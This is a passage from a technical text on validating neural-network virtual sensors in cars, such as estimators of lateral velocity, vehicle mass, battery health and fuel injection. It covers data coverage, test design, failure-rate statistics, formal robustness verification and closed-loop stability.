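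Checking each input's range separately is weaker still, because every reading can fall within its range even when the combination is new. Schäfke and colleagues found that their three vehicles reached the same lateral velocity at different combinations of lateral acceleration and turning rate.

It is harder to collect data that cover the operating conditions when a network's input includes past signal values. The network that Schäfke and colleagues chose takes five signals over 250 time steps, or 1,250 numbers for each estimate. Engineers cannot divide a 1,250-dimensional space into bins and collect data for every bin, so they have to summarise the history with a few quantities, such as the fastest change and the time spent in a turn, and then argue that these quantities are the important ones.

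That argument still depends on expert judgement. In EASA's *MLEAP* project, which ended in 2024, Airbus Protect and two partners identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, then tested existing tools on aviation data. None of the tools could isolate even a subset of these factors, and all needed rigorous expert analysis. A coverage percentage is therefore useful for finding gaps, but a high percentage does not prove that the data are sufficient.

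### Information that more data cannot supply

Even perfect coverage is no help if the inputs do not determine the answer. Suppose a network has to estimate a car's mass from the driving force $F$ and the acceleration $a$. Without air and rolling resistance,

$$F = m\,(a + g\sin\theta)$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\theta$ is the slope angle. Let the force be 3,000 N and the acceleration 1 m/s². For a 1,500 kg car, $F/m$ is 2 m/s², so gravity must account for 1 m/s², which corresponds to a slope of about 10%. For a 2,000 kg car, $F/m$ is 1.5 m/s² and the slope is about 5%.

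The network receives the same two numbers in both cases, so it must return the same mass. If it was trained on squared error, its best answer is the average mass among training examples with those readings. With equal numbers of the two cars, that is 1,750 kg, which is wrong by 250 kg for both. Another million recordings would only make the average more precise. If all the training drives had been on flat roads, the network would have learned $m = F/a$, which would pass any test on flat roads but give 3,000 kg for these readings.

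One remedy is to add an accelerometer aligned with the car's length. It measures the sum $a + g\sin\theta$, so dividing the force by its reading gives the mass. This works only if the signal is good enough. In *Recursive Least Squares with Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng found the accelerometers and tilt sensors too noisy to use in truck experiments in California.

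A history of readings can also supply the missing information. If the driver eases off until the acceleration is 0.5 m/s², with the slope unchanged, the lighter car needs 2,250 N and the heavier one 2,000 N. Dividing the change in force by the change in acceleration gives 1,500 kg for the lighter car and 2,000 kg for the heavier one. This only works if the acceleration changes. Vahidi and colleagues note that nobody can determine both mass and slope while a truck holds constant acceleration in one gear. With enough variation, their estimator came within 5% of the true mass.

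Ordinary driving does not always vary a vehicle's acceleration enough to give a good estimate of its mass. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes four normal drives in which a truck sped up and then slowed down. Two gave good mass estimates and two gave poor ones. The researchers then designed driving profiles with enough variation to reach a specified accuracy and confirmed them on a Scania truck with two different loads. The operating domain of a virtual mass sensor should therefore specify how much the acceleration must vary before the controller may use a new estimate.

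Missing information can also cause errors in physical models. *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell* (Cornejo, Meyer-Schwickerath and colleagues, 2026) studied a reused battery with 324 cells in 27 modules. A model fitted without the individual cell voltages followed the average cell and missed the weakest ones, which limit what a module can deliver. It overestimated health by up to 31% and charge by up to 23%.

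Engineers can look for this problem before they train a network. They search the recordings for pairs of nearly identical inputs and compare the true values. If the true values differ widely, no network with those inputs can be accurate for those pairs.

Adding inputs can make a network less accurate on vehicles it was not trained on. When Schäfke and colleagues added drive and brake torque to eight other signals, the average error on the training car, a compact, hardly changed, from 0.028 to 0.026 m/s. On the two other vehicles it rose from 0.368 to 0.458 m/s, probably because the network had learned how the compact car responds to torque, and the same torque accelerates a heavier vehicle less.

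### The reference has errors too

The "true" values in a test come from another instrument. Schäfke and colleagues used a satellite-aided inertial unit with a specified error of 0.1° in sideslip angle, the angle between where a car points and where it is moving. At 20 m/s, 0.1° corresponds to a lateral velocity of about 0.035 m/s. The network's measured error on the training car was 0.025 m/s, so it is hard to tell the network's error from the reference's. The reference is accurate enough to reveal an error of 0.5 m/s on the van. A constant error in the unit might not show up, since the network would share it.

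The tolerance in a safety requirement has to cover the reference error as well as the network's error. If the battery reference can be wrong by 1 point, the network's estimate has to stay within 5 points of the reference to meet the 6-point tolerance.

The position of a reference sensor also matters. *Sensitivity-Orthogonal Residual Learning for Adaptive Sideslip and Cornering Stiffness Estimation* (2026) describes tests with an optical velocity sensor whose readings the researchers converted to the car's centre of gravity, because different points of a turning car move sideways at different speeds. At a turn rate of 0.5 radians per second, a 10 cm error in the sensor's recorded position changes the calculated sideways speed by 0.05 m/s. Sometimes the best reference comes from outside the vehicle. Vahidi and colleagues found satellite elevation data noisy and often corrupted, so they took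 the slope of their test road from the highway department's construction plans.

### Splitting the data by journey and vehicle

A test is only informative if the test data differ from the training data in the way that new journeys and new cars will. Schäfke and colleagues cut their recordings into overlapping windows, each starting one sample after the last, so neighbouring windows of 250 samples share 249. They split the data between training and testing by whole manoeuvre. Assigning windows at random would have weakened the test in the same way as Rastogi and Saini's alternating samples. *Sensitivity-Orthogonal* reports a model fitted on six drives and evaluated on four others, one of them on a different track.

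Splitting the data by journey can still leave the same vehicle in both the training and test sets. The results of Schäfke and colleagues show how much error this can hide. The table gives root-mean-square errors in lateral velocity, in m/s, for two versions of the network and for a Kalman filter, all fitted only to the compact car. For the second version, the researchers added mirrored copies of the drives and simulated accelerometer offsets to the training data.

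| Vehicle | Network | Network with added training data | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact car (training vehicle) | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| SUV | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.250 |
| Van | 0.511 | 0.433 | 0.185 |

The first network's error was almost ten times as large on the SUV as on the compact car, and about twenty times as large on the van. The filter also lost accuracy, partly because the researchers left the compact car's mass and dimensions in it, which an engineer would normally replace. On the van, the filter was still more than twice as accurate as either network. On the SUV, the accuracy ranking depended on the manoeuvre. The researchers recorded each vehicle in a single campaign with its own track and drivers, so they could not separate the effect of the vehicle from the effects of the driving and the sensors.

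On some tasks, networks transfer better to other vehicles. Kontos, Bódis and Vathy-Fogarassy (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Long Short-Term Memory-Based Neural Network Model*, trained a small network to predict an SUV's turning rate 0.2 seconds ahead. In aggressive driving, its mean absolute error was 0.38 degrees per second on that SUV and about 0.81 on a larger one. The network also receives the current turning rate, which the car measures. This probably keeps its predictions from straying far, but a virtual sensor for a quantity the car doesn't measure lacks that kind of input.

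Kontos and colleagues also show why results need to be reported by condition. With one front tyre at 1.5 bar instead of 2.3, the error in aggressive driving more than doubled, to about 0.79 degrees per second. Averaged over all driving styles, it rose only from 0.32 to 0.44. They conclude that the network suits safety-critical use because its mean error stays below 3 degrees per second. That conclusion is too strong, because a low mean can hide dangerous errors, and the tests only support claims about speeds up to 50 km/h.

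Data that influenced the design cannot serve as the final test. Schäfke and colleagues tried 1,000 configurations for each set of inputs, and they warn that the best configuration's score is too optimistic because it was selected and scored on the same data. They used some of the van's recordings to choose inputs and training methods but did not use the SUV's data for any decision, so the SUV results are less biased evidence.

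### Producing rare and dangerous conditions

Ordinary driving rarely produces the conditions that matter most for safety, so engineers create them. Ford's engineers forced misfires to train the DB9's detector. Kontos and colleagues let air out of one tyre at a time and used five 20 kg sandbags to stand in for each passenger. On a test bench, engineers can hold a motor near its temperature limit for an hour or charge a cold battery inside a protective chamber. They can also plan the test points to cover the whole operating range, as Chouhan and colleagues did for their engine.

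Simulation can reach states that are impractical to create on a real vehicle. In the real-car part of the *Sensitivity-Orthogonal* tests, the researchers could not change the tyres' stiffness, so they entered a wrong stiffness in their model instead. But a simulator has its own errors, and a network that passes 10,000 simulated emergencies may have learned a simplification in the simulator's tyre model. Schäfke and colleagues point out that the simulator would also have to reproduce the production sensors and their delays, and that moving from simulated to real vehicles needs separate validation.

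Engineers can also alter real recordings. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) added ten kinds of sensor fault, including drift, offset and sticking, to one input at a time in nine datasets that cover quantities such as battery charge and tyre temperature. Each of the six model types they tested became no better than always guessing the training data's average under at least one fault. Such a test needs no new test drives and can show which sensor's ageing deserves attention first.

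### What a test without failures can establish

Suppose the network passes every test. If it fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 journeys without a failure, an engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the network fails in fewer than about 1% of such journeys.

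Demonstrating a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour would take about $3\times10^8$ failure-free hours. With cars running day and night, that is about 34,000 years for one car or 34 years for a thousand. A single failure during the test would raise this to about $4.7\times10^8$ hours.

The trials also have to be independent. A network that fails in severe cold may fail for the whole of a cold journey, so 20,000 samples from 20 journeys are closer to 20 trials than to 20,000. The bound on the failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. With 3,000 journeys and no failures, the overall bound is 0.1%, but if only 30 of those journeys took place in severe cold, the bound for severe cold is about 10%.

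ISO 26262 sets failure-rate limits for hardware but not for software, so a developer does not have to drive 300 million hours to comply with it. However, the hardware limit does not cover wrong estimates from a network running on healthy hardware. The failure rates that feasible testing can demonstrate are several orders of magnitude higher than $10^{-8}$ per hour, so the safety argument also needs either mathematical bounds on the network's error or a monitor and fallback that keep the system safe when the network is wrong.

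Targeted tests can bound a failure rate with much less testing than ordinary driving requires. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once per 1,000 hours of driving, and the network passes 3,000 independent bench trials in that condition. It then fails in fewer than about one in 1,000 occurrences, so this condition contributes fewer than $10^{-6}$ failures per hour. Ordinary driving would take three million failure-free hours to give the same bound. The bound holds only if the bench is realistic and the estimate of how often the condition occurs is correct, and it excludes failures in other conditions.

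### Which evidence lapses after a change

All of this evidence describes a particular set of weights in a particular system. When something changes, the developer has to work out what still holds:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A part or sensor ages beyond the tested range | Accuracy tests, data coverage | Tests of the code and processor |
| A workshop fits a part of a different design | Accuracy tests that relied on the old part | Tests of the code and processor |
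| Engineers retrain the network | All accuracy tests and error bounds | Recordings, reference checks, error tolerance |
| An update changes the controller | Closed-loop tests, data coverage, possibly the error tolerance | Error bounds for a fixed region of inputs |
| The network moves to a new processor | Tests of the converted network | Data coverage, error tolerance |

A controller update can invalidate evidence about a neural network even if the network itself hasn't changed. In the battery example, an update that doubles the charging rate cuts the time allowed for detecting a large underestimate from two minutes to one. The higher currents may also fall outside the range covered by the recorded data.

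Retraining a network can change its accuracy even when the data and settings stay the same. Schäfke and colleagues trained each network nine times from different random starting weights. For the version with added training data, the error on the van averaged 0.433 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.023 m/s. If a car's network kept learning on the road, each update of its weights would invalidate the earlier evidence of its accuracy. Repeated retraining also makes the test set a less reliable measure of accuracy, because engineers who have seen the results tend to choose changes that improve them. They therefore need new test recordings from time to time.

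Ageing is harder to handle because it happens without a documented change. The developer can test with worn parts, or with new parts aged quickly on a bench, and then limit the operating domain to the ages tested. This works only if the car can determine the age of its parts by the relevant measure.

A large field study suggests that electric vehicles often cannot report their own battery health accurately. In *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed 1,114 electric vehicles for about a year. As an independent reference, they measured the charge that entered the battery between two fixed voltages during slow charging. This charge falls as capacity declines. Among small commercial vehicles, it differed by 24.7% between the most and least heavily used quarters of the group, while the health figure reported by the vehicles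 differed by only 0.4 percentage points. The highest correlation between reported health and measured charge on any platform was 0.62, in a selected group of 19 vehicles, and it disappeared in the wider sample of 63.

The study shows that an estimate of ageing needs its own validation before a safety argument relies on it. Because the carmakers' algorithms are secret, it does not show whether neural networks do better or worse than other methods. Some of its authors work for a company, Betterwhy.

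### Field data after the sensor has gone

Park and colleagues' method also shows how to check an estimate without the original sensor, by using ordinary situations that reveal the true value. Battery capacity can be measured during slow charging. After a car has stood overnight, its rotor is close to the temperature of the surrounding metal, so a network that estimates the rotor to be 20 degrees hotter than that metal is wrong. These checks test the estimate only in those situations, and a cold rotor gives no evidence about errors near the temperature at which magnets lose their strength.

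For those conditions, the maker can leave the physical sensor in a small reference fleet, or measure parts when cars come in for service. The reference vehicles should include the oldest and most heavily used, because a fleet of new company cars would not show the effects of ageing. More detailed operating data can also replace some measurements. Cornejo and colleagues had the voltage of every battery cell and estimated each cell's health from operating data alone. They found two faulty cells, which a reference measurement confirmed.

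Customer cars can report their input signals, which show whether the fleet has moved outside the operating domain but not how large the estimation errors are. A million cars would accumulate $3\times10^8$ hours after 300 hours of driving each. Those hours would count as failure-free only if each car could detect a wrong estimate.

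## Bounding the estimate's error under sensor noise

Tests can only sample the errors that sensor noise causes. For a small network, an engineer can also calculate a limit that holds for every disturbance up to a stated size. The *worst-case error* is the largest error that any disturbance within a stated set can produce:

$$E(x,y)=\max_{z\in B(x)}|f(z)-y|$$

Here $x$ is a recorded input, $y$ is the true value, and $B(x)$ contains every input that the sensors might report instead of $x$. If each reading can be wrong by up to 1%, $B(x)$ is a box around $x$ with one dimension per reading.

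The bound covers only the disturbances in this set, so the engineer has to choose the set with the sensors in mind. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) distinguishes noise on one signal from noise on all of them, and noise at one moment from noise throughout the recording. An electrical spike might disturb a single reading, while a worn sensor disturbs every reading of its signal. For a network that takes five signals over 250 time steps, the set has one dimension for the spike, 250 for the worn sensor and 1,250 if all the signals are noisy throughout.

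### Interval, dual and exact bounds

The following network has two inputs and two hidden units, so its bounds can be worked out by hand:

$$f = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves others unchanged. At the input (0.6, 0.5), both units output 0.1, so $f=1$. Suppose noise can shift each input by up to 0.01.

*Interval arithmetic* replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit and carries these limits through the network. The first input lies between 0.59 and 0.61 and the second between 0.49 and 0.51. Both $x_1+x_2-1$ and $x_1-x_2$ then lie between 0.08 and 0.12. The output's lower limit is $1+0.08-0.12=0.96$ and its upper limit is $1+0.12-0.08=1.04$, so the bound is 1 ± 0.04.

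This range is twice as wide as it needs to be. To reach 0.96, $x_1$ would have to be 0.59 in one unit and 0.61 in the other at the same moment. Both units stay above zero throughout the box, so ReLU changes nothing and the formula reduces to

$$f = 1+(x_1+x_2-1)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$$

The exact range is therefore 1 ± 0.02. If the true value is 1.01, the worst-case error is 0.03, because the network's error without noise adds to the effect of the noise.

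*Linear bounds* keep track of how the units depend on the same inputs. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit stays on one side of zero, a single line describes it exactly, so here the method also gives 1 ± 0.02. The lines become inexact when a unit's input can be either negative or positive. With noise of 0.15 instead of 0.01, both units' inputs range from −0.2 to 0.4. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that crosses zero, Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, use two parallel lines:

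$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(v-l)$$

In the example the slope is 2/3 and the lines are 0.13 apart. For the upper limit of $f$, the engineer takes the upper line for the unit that $f$ adds and the lower line for the unit it subtracts:

$$f \le 1+\tfrac23(x_1+x_2-1)+0.13-\tfrac23(x_1-x_2) = 1.13+\tfrac23(2x_2-1)$$

The first input cancels again, and the largest possible $x_2$, 0.65, gives an upper limit of 1.33. Repeating the steps with the lines exchanged gives a lower limit of 0.67.

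Wong and colleagues calculated such limits for fuel injection with the *dual bound*, a method from optimisation theory. Once straight lines enclose every ReLU, finding the largest output is a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear programme has a dual, a minimisation problem in which any permissible solution gives an upper limit on the original maximum. The software therefore only needs a permissible solution, which it constructs in a single backward pass through the network. Repeating this for $-f$ gives the lower limit. In the example, the dual bound is again 1 ± 0.33. It takes so little computation that an optimiser can recalculate it at every step of training.

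*Exact verification* removes the remaining slack by treating each unit that crosses zero as a switch. In a mixed-integer linear programme, a unit with input $v$ and output $h$ gets a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge v,\qquad h\le u\,d,\qquad h\le v-l(1-d)$$

With $d=1$ these constraints force $h=v$, and with $d=0$ they force $h=0$. The solver searches for the switch settings that give the largest output. If both units are on, $f=2x_2$, which is at most 1.3. If only the added unit is on, $f=x_1+x_2$ and $x_1$ cannot exceed $x_2$, so the maximum is again 1.3. If the added unit is off, $f$ cannot exceed 1. The exact range is therefore 1 ± 0.30.

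| Noise on each input | Interval arithmetic | Linear or dual bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.02 | ± 0.02 |
| 0.15 | ± 0.40 | ± 0.33 | ± 0.30 |

The number of combinations doubles with each switch, so 32 switches have about 4.3 billion. Solvers avoid checking most of them by calculating a linear bound for a whole group of combinations and discarding the group if the bound shows it cannot contain the maximum. Solving time still depends heavily on how many units can cross zero, and more noise lets more units cross, which makes the same network harder to verify.

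An engineer can also search for a disturbance that causes a large error by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that increases the error. The worst-case error is at least as large as any error found this way, and no larger than the bound given by a proof.

### The fuel-injection study

Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Bosch applied all of these methods except simple intervals to their 32-unit fuel-injection estimator and its 1,000 test points. They allowed an error of 1% in every reading from the time-series sensor and 0.1% in the single reading from the other sensor, based on the noise they had observed.

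They then measured the mean relative error on the test set under several conditions. For random noise, they averaged over 1,000 draws from the permitted box. The search took ten steps, each a quarter of the permitted noise. The last two columns of the table give the exact worst case and the dual bound.

| Training method | No added noise | Random noise | Worst noise found by search | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
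|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
| With random noise added to the data | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Robust for large injections only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Random noise hardly affected the standard network, but the worst noise multiplied its error by almost seven. Adding random noise to the training data helped only a little, because random draws almost never come near the worst combination of noise values.

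*Robust training* makes the network less sensitive by including the bound in the quantity that training minimises. At each step, the software calculates a lower limit $\ell$ and an upper limit $u$ on the network's output within the noise box. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\max\left((\ell-y)^2,\;(u-y)^2\right)$$

instead of the ordinary squared error. This cut the exact worst case from 45.63% to 16.51%. It also made the dual bound almost exact, probably because training had minimised that bound directly. The price was a higher error without added noise, which rose from 6.61% to 10.78%.

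The exact check took 15 to 20 minutes per network for all 1,000 test points, or about a second per point. The check is fast enough to repeat after every retraining.

Since large injections mattered more in this application, Wong and colleagues also tried training the network to be robust only for injections between 60% and 100% of the maximum. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary squared error on all the data (weight 0.8) and the robust error on the large injections (weight 0.2). In that upper range, the new network's error without noise was 3%, slightly above the standard network's 2.7%, while the verified worst-case error fell from 17.78% to 10.69%.

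Targeted training left the smallest injections almost unprotected. In the lowest fifth of the range, the average worst-case error was 107%, compared with 35% when robust training covered the whole range. This would matter for an engine that divides its fuel into several small injections. Because the choice of target range affects safety, it should be based on the hazard analysis.

### Two limits of the verified figure

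Wong and colleagues calculated the 16.51% by finding the most damaging noise for each of the 1,000 test points and averaging the resulting errors. The average would be the same if 990 points had a worst-case error of 15% and the other ten had 166%. A safety argument therefore needs the maximum over the test points, or the number of points that exceed the error tolerance. The exact method already calculates the worst case for each point, so reporting them would take no extra work.

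Even the maximum would cover only small boxes around 1,000 recorded inputs. To cover the space between them, the engineer can divide the operating domain into larger boxes and verify each one. This is feasible when the network has few input variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification software whose 2026 edition includes control tasks with two to six state variables, in which a property has to hold throughout a bounded state space. But if each estimate uses 100 readings, halving the range of each reading would already produce $2^{100}$ boxes, too many to verify.

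A second obstacle is that nobody has measured the true value between the test points, so the engineer needs something else to compare the network with. One of the contest's tasks, for an aircraft taxiing controller, is to check whether a network stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear model in each region. A virtual sensor could be compared with an existing lookup table in the same way. The check would inherit the table's errors, but it would rule out wild estimates between the recorded points.

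The verified bound also covers only errors in the sensor readings, not changes in how the readings relate to the true value. If deposits narrow an injector's nozzle, for example, the same sensor signals correspond to less fuel, but the network still returns the estimate it learned for a clean nozzle. The bound doesn't apply to this error because the signals were not disturbed. Low sensitivity to noise also doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. A network that always returns the same number has no sensitivity to noise, and one that cannot tell a heavier car from a steeper slope, as in the car-mass example, could have almost none and still estimate the mass wrongly.

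A small noise bound is therefore useful only together with the evidence on inputs, data coverage and reference error described earlier.

### Is real noise ever this bad?

One objection to worst-case bounds is that sensor errors aren't chosen to mislead the network. Wong and colleagues accept that a fuel-injection sensor may never encounter the worst case. For example, suppose an estimate is the sum of 100 equally weighted readings, each with an independent random error of up to 1%. The worst case, in which all 100 errors have the same sign and full size, is about 17 standard deviations from the mean. Even half that error is almost nine standard deviations away, which is too rare to matter in any fleet.

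Robust training can increase the error if the noise is random. Under random noise, the robust network's error was 10.89%, compared with 8.76% for the standard network and 7.86% for the network trained on data with added noise. A maker who chose the robust network would accept a larger error on ordinary injections as protection against a noise pattern that might never occur.

However, the calculation depends on the errors being independent, and many sensor errors are not. If a sensor's calibration drifts by 1%, all 100 readings shift in the same direction, which is the worst case in the example above. A drop in supply voltage can shift several sensors together, and electrical interference can repeat in step with the engine. In a network with both positive and negative weights, a constant offset partly cancels, but some other regular pattern may not. Harmful disturbances do not require an attacker,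 as the sensor-fault tests by Brandt and colleagues showed.

Worst-case bounds also need no probability distribution. An engineer can support a 1% limit on a sensor's error with its data sheet and a test at the end of the production line. Estimating how often 100 readings err together, down to the rates that matter for safety, would take far more data than any test programme could supply. If the worst-case error is within the error tolerance, the engineer doesn't need that estimate. If it exceeds the tolerance, the network may still be safe, but the engineer has to examine more closely which disturbances are realistic.

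The best compromise is often to use a more realistic set of disturbances. The engineer could split the 1% into a shared offset of up to 0.8% and an independent error of up to 0.2% per reading. A mixed-integer solver can handle these limits because they are linear constraints. They also exclude patterns in which neighbouring readings jump up and down by the full 1%. The worst case is then smaller, and each part of the disturbance has a physical explanation. The fuel-injection study did not use such a set, so its 45.63% for the standard network is probably higher than a realistic set would give.

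Newer work offers probabilistic alternatives. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (2025) treats the inputs as random and bounds the probability distribution of the output. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calculates how far the input can move before the output could shift by more than an acceptable amount. The calculation uses estimates of the output's variance and slope, so the result has a stated probability of being wrong. These methods suit random noise, but a shared offset still needs separate treatment.

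### What verifiers can handle now

Verification software has improved greatly since 2020. Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like the other leading tools, it calculates linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are too loose. A deliberately simple entry that calculated linear bounds without splitting produced only 544 proofs.

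A fuel-injection network with a few thousand parameters is small by the contest's standards. The contest network closest to it in size is a sentence classifier with 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters, for which the organisers allowed 20 seconds per problem. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

However, the number of weights doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The competition still includes a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Because the input regions are large, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Current tools reach their limit on image-recognition networks. On six that their developers had trained specifically to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. An onboard estimator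 with a few dozen hidden units and realistic sensor noise is well within the feasible range, but one that reads long histories through several large layers may not be.

Most of the contest's problems concern classification, where the property to prove is that the chosen category stays the same. For an estimator, the proof must bound a continuous output, and fewer problems test this. Those that do include predicting the operating settings of a power grid, locating records in a database, and estimating remaining component life, a task from Collins Aerospace that a later section covers.

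Pal and colleagues verified estimators of battery charge and of a turbine engine's remaining life. For each time step, they calculated the range of outputs that noise could produce and compared it with a permitted range. Their stricter measure counts the time steps at which the whole output range is permitted. The other gives partial credit when only part of the output range is permitted. For example, if noise could produce errors between 4 and 8 points and the tolerance were 6, the time step would get 50% credit, even though the error could exceed the tolerance. Only the stricter measure suits a safety requirement. It covers just the recorded signal, although Pal and colleagues call it a measure of global robustness.

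The verifier can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, and one from the winner. An engineer can reduce this risk by running two tools, but the tools may share code. The simple entry mentioned above, for example, uses the same library for linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, so a fault in that library could make both produce the same false proof. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that separate software can check.

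### Estimators with memory

Many virtual sensors use *recurrent networks*, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next. Verification software usually unrolls such a network into a long chain with one layer per time step, so any slack in the bounds at an early step carries into every later one. Lin and Hong reduce this slack by splitting selected units at zero, starting with the earliest time steps, because tighter bounds there also tighten the later ones. They proved more cases this way than with linear bounds alone, though for classifiers of images and pen strokes rather than for estimators.

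The closest recent work to a virtual sensor is *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025). It bounds the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest factor by which a network can amplify a change in its input:

$$\|f(v_2)-f(v_1)\| \le L\,\|v_2-v_1\|$$

In the two-input example, $L=2$. Noise of 0.01 on each input moves the input vector by at most $0.01\sqrt2\approx0.014$, so the output moves by at most 0.028. This bound is looser than the exact 0.02 but tighter than the interval bound, and it holds for every input, including those between the test points.

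Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 recurrent networks to estimate the water levels in three simulated tanks from the inflows. During training, they penalised recurrent weights that could amplify a disturbance from step to step, because otherwise there might be no single bound for all sequence lengths. The certified bound on amplification was less than 1% above the largest amplification that a targeted search found for one-step sequences, and about 30% above it for long sequences. Ten million random trials found much smaller amplification than the search did, so random testing alone would have made the networks look safer than they were.

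Sensitivity was highest for short sequences, because an error in the network's initial state had not yet faded. Sensitivity levelled off after about ten steps. A virtual sensor in a car starts with an uncertain internal state each time the driver switches the car on, so its first estimates may need a wider tolerance or a short delay before the controller uses them. These results came from simulated tanks, and a real sensor could take longer to settle.

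Both approaches assume that the estimate does not influence later inputs. *Luré-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) addresses recurrent virtual sensors inside a control loop, where this assumption fails.

### From the proof to the controller's arithmetic

Most proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but an engine controller rounds them. In single-precision arithmetic, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1, and a different order of operations can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and every verifier they tested missed it. In an ordinary small network, rounding probably matters far less than sensor noise, but the engineer still has to show this for the weights and processor used in the product.

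Researchers are working on proofs that include rounding, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Rounding may be easier to account for on cheap controllers. Many use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, and Szász and colleagues note that developers can bound the rounding error in this arithmetic. If rounding can shift the fuel estimate by at most 0.2% of its full range, the engineer can add that amount to the worst-case error. The exact check should then use the weights after conversion to fixed point.

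## Checking the control loop that uses the estimate

The error bounds for sensor noise treat the network's input as given, but in a closed loop each input depends on earlier estimates. An engineer therefore has to check the network, the controller and the machine together.

### How an accurate estimate can destabilise a loop

Take a machine with a single state $x$, its distance from a target. At each time step,

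$$x' = ax + bu,\qquad u=-k(x+e)$$

where $x'$ is the next value of $x$, $u$ is the controller's command, $k$ is the controller's gain and $e$ is the error in the estimate. With $a=1.1$, the deviation grows by 10% per step if the controller does nothing. With $b=1$, $k=0.6$ and an exact estimate, it halves at every step, because $1.1-0.6=0.5$.

If the estimate is exact but two steps old, it is wrong by only about 2% in a recording where $x$ changes by 1% per step, so it would look accurate. In the loop, however, the deviation swings with a period of about 11 steps, and the swings grow by about 0.4% per step. During these swings, $x$ changes so fast that the lag causes errors as large as the swings. A network that averages over a long window of readings to suppress noise can introduce this lag.

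Errors can also depend on the state. In the tests by Schäfke and colleagues, the estimate of the van's lateral velocity levelled off at about half the true value. Suppose that the network in the example learned from deviations of up to 1 and returns 1 for anything larger. The controller's strongest correction is then 0.6. The machine still recovers from a deviation of 3, which shrinks to $1.1\times3-0.6=2.7$, but a deviation of 7 grows to $1.1\times7-0.6=7.1$. Any deviation above 6 keeps growing. Such deviations are far outside the recorded data, so an accuracy test on those data would not reveal the problem.

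While engineers record training data, the controller usually uses the reference sensor and keeps the machine near its target, so the data often lack states far from that target. Once the network replaces the sensor, its errors can push the machine into those missing states, where the errors may be even larger. The final tests therefore have to run with the network in the control loop, first in simulation and then on a test bench.

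### A bound for the simplest loop

Suppose that tests and noise bounds support the limit $|e|\le\varepsilon+\delta|x|$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed error and $\delta$ is the part that grows with the deviation. Substituting the command into the first equation gives $x'=(a-bk)x-bke$, so

$$|x'|\le\rho\,|x|+|bk|\,\varepsilon,\qquad \rho=|a-bk|+|bk|\,\delta$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, the effect of the starting deviation shrinks by at least this factor at every step. The fixed errors keep adding to the deviation, but older contributions fade, and their sum approaches a limit:

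$$\frac{|bk|\,\varepsilon}{1-|a-bk|-|bk|\,\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\rho$ is $0.5+0.06=0.56$ and the limit is $0.012/0.44$, or about 0.027. The machine ends up within about that distance of its target but may never settle exactly on it, which control engineers call *practical stability*. *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) claims a probabilistic form of this stability for a learned controller in a chemical-reactor example.

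With $\delta=0.9$, $\rho$ is 1.04 and the test is inconclusive. If the estimate is always 90% too low, $x'=1.04x$ and the deviation grows without limit, but if it is always 90% too high, $x'=-0.04x$ and the deviation vanishes almost at once. The engineer therefore needs to know the direction of the error as well as its size.

This error limit handles lag poorly. When an oscillating deviation passes through zero, an estimate that lags by two steps is still far from zero, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be about as large as the swing. The engineer can instead add the last two values of $x$ to the model as extra states and analyse the larger system.

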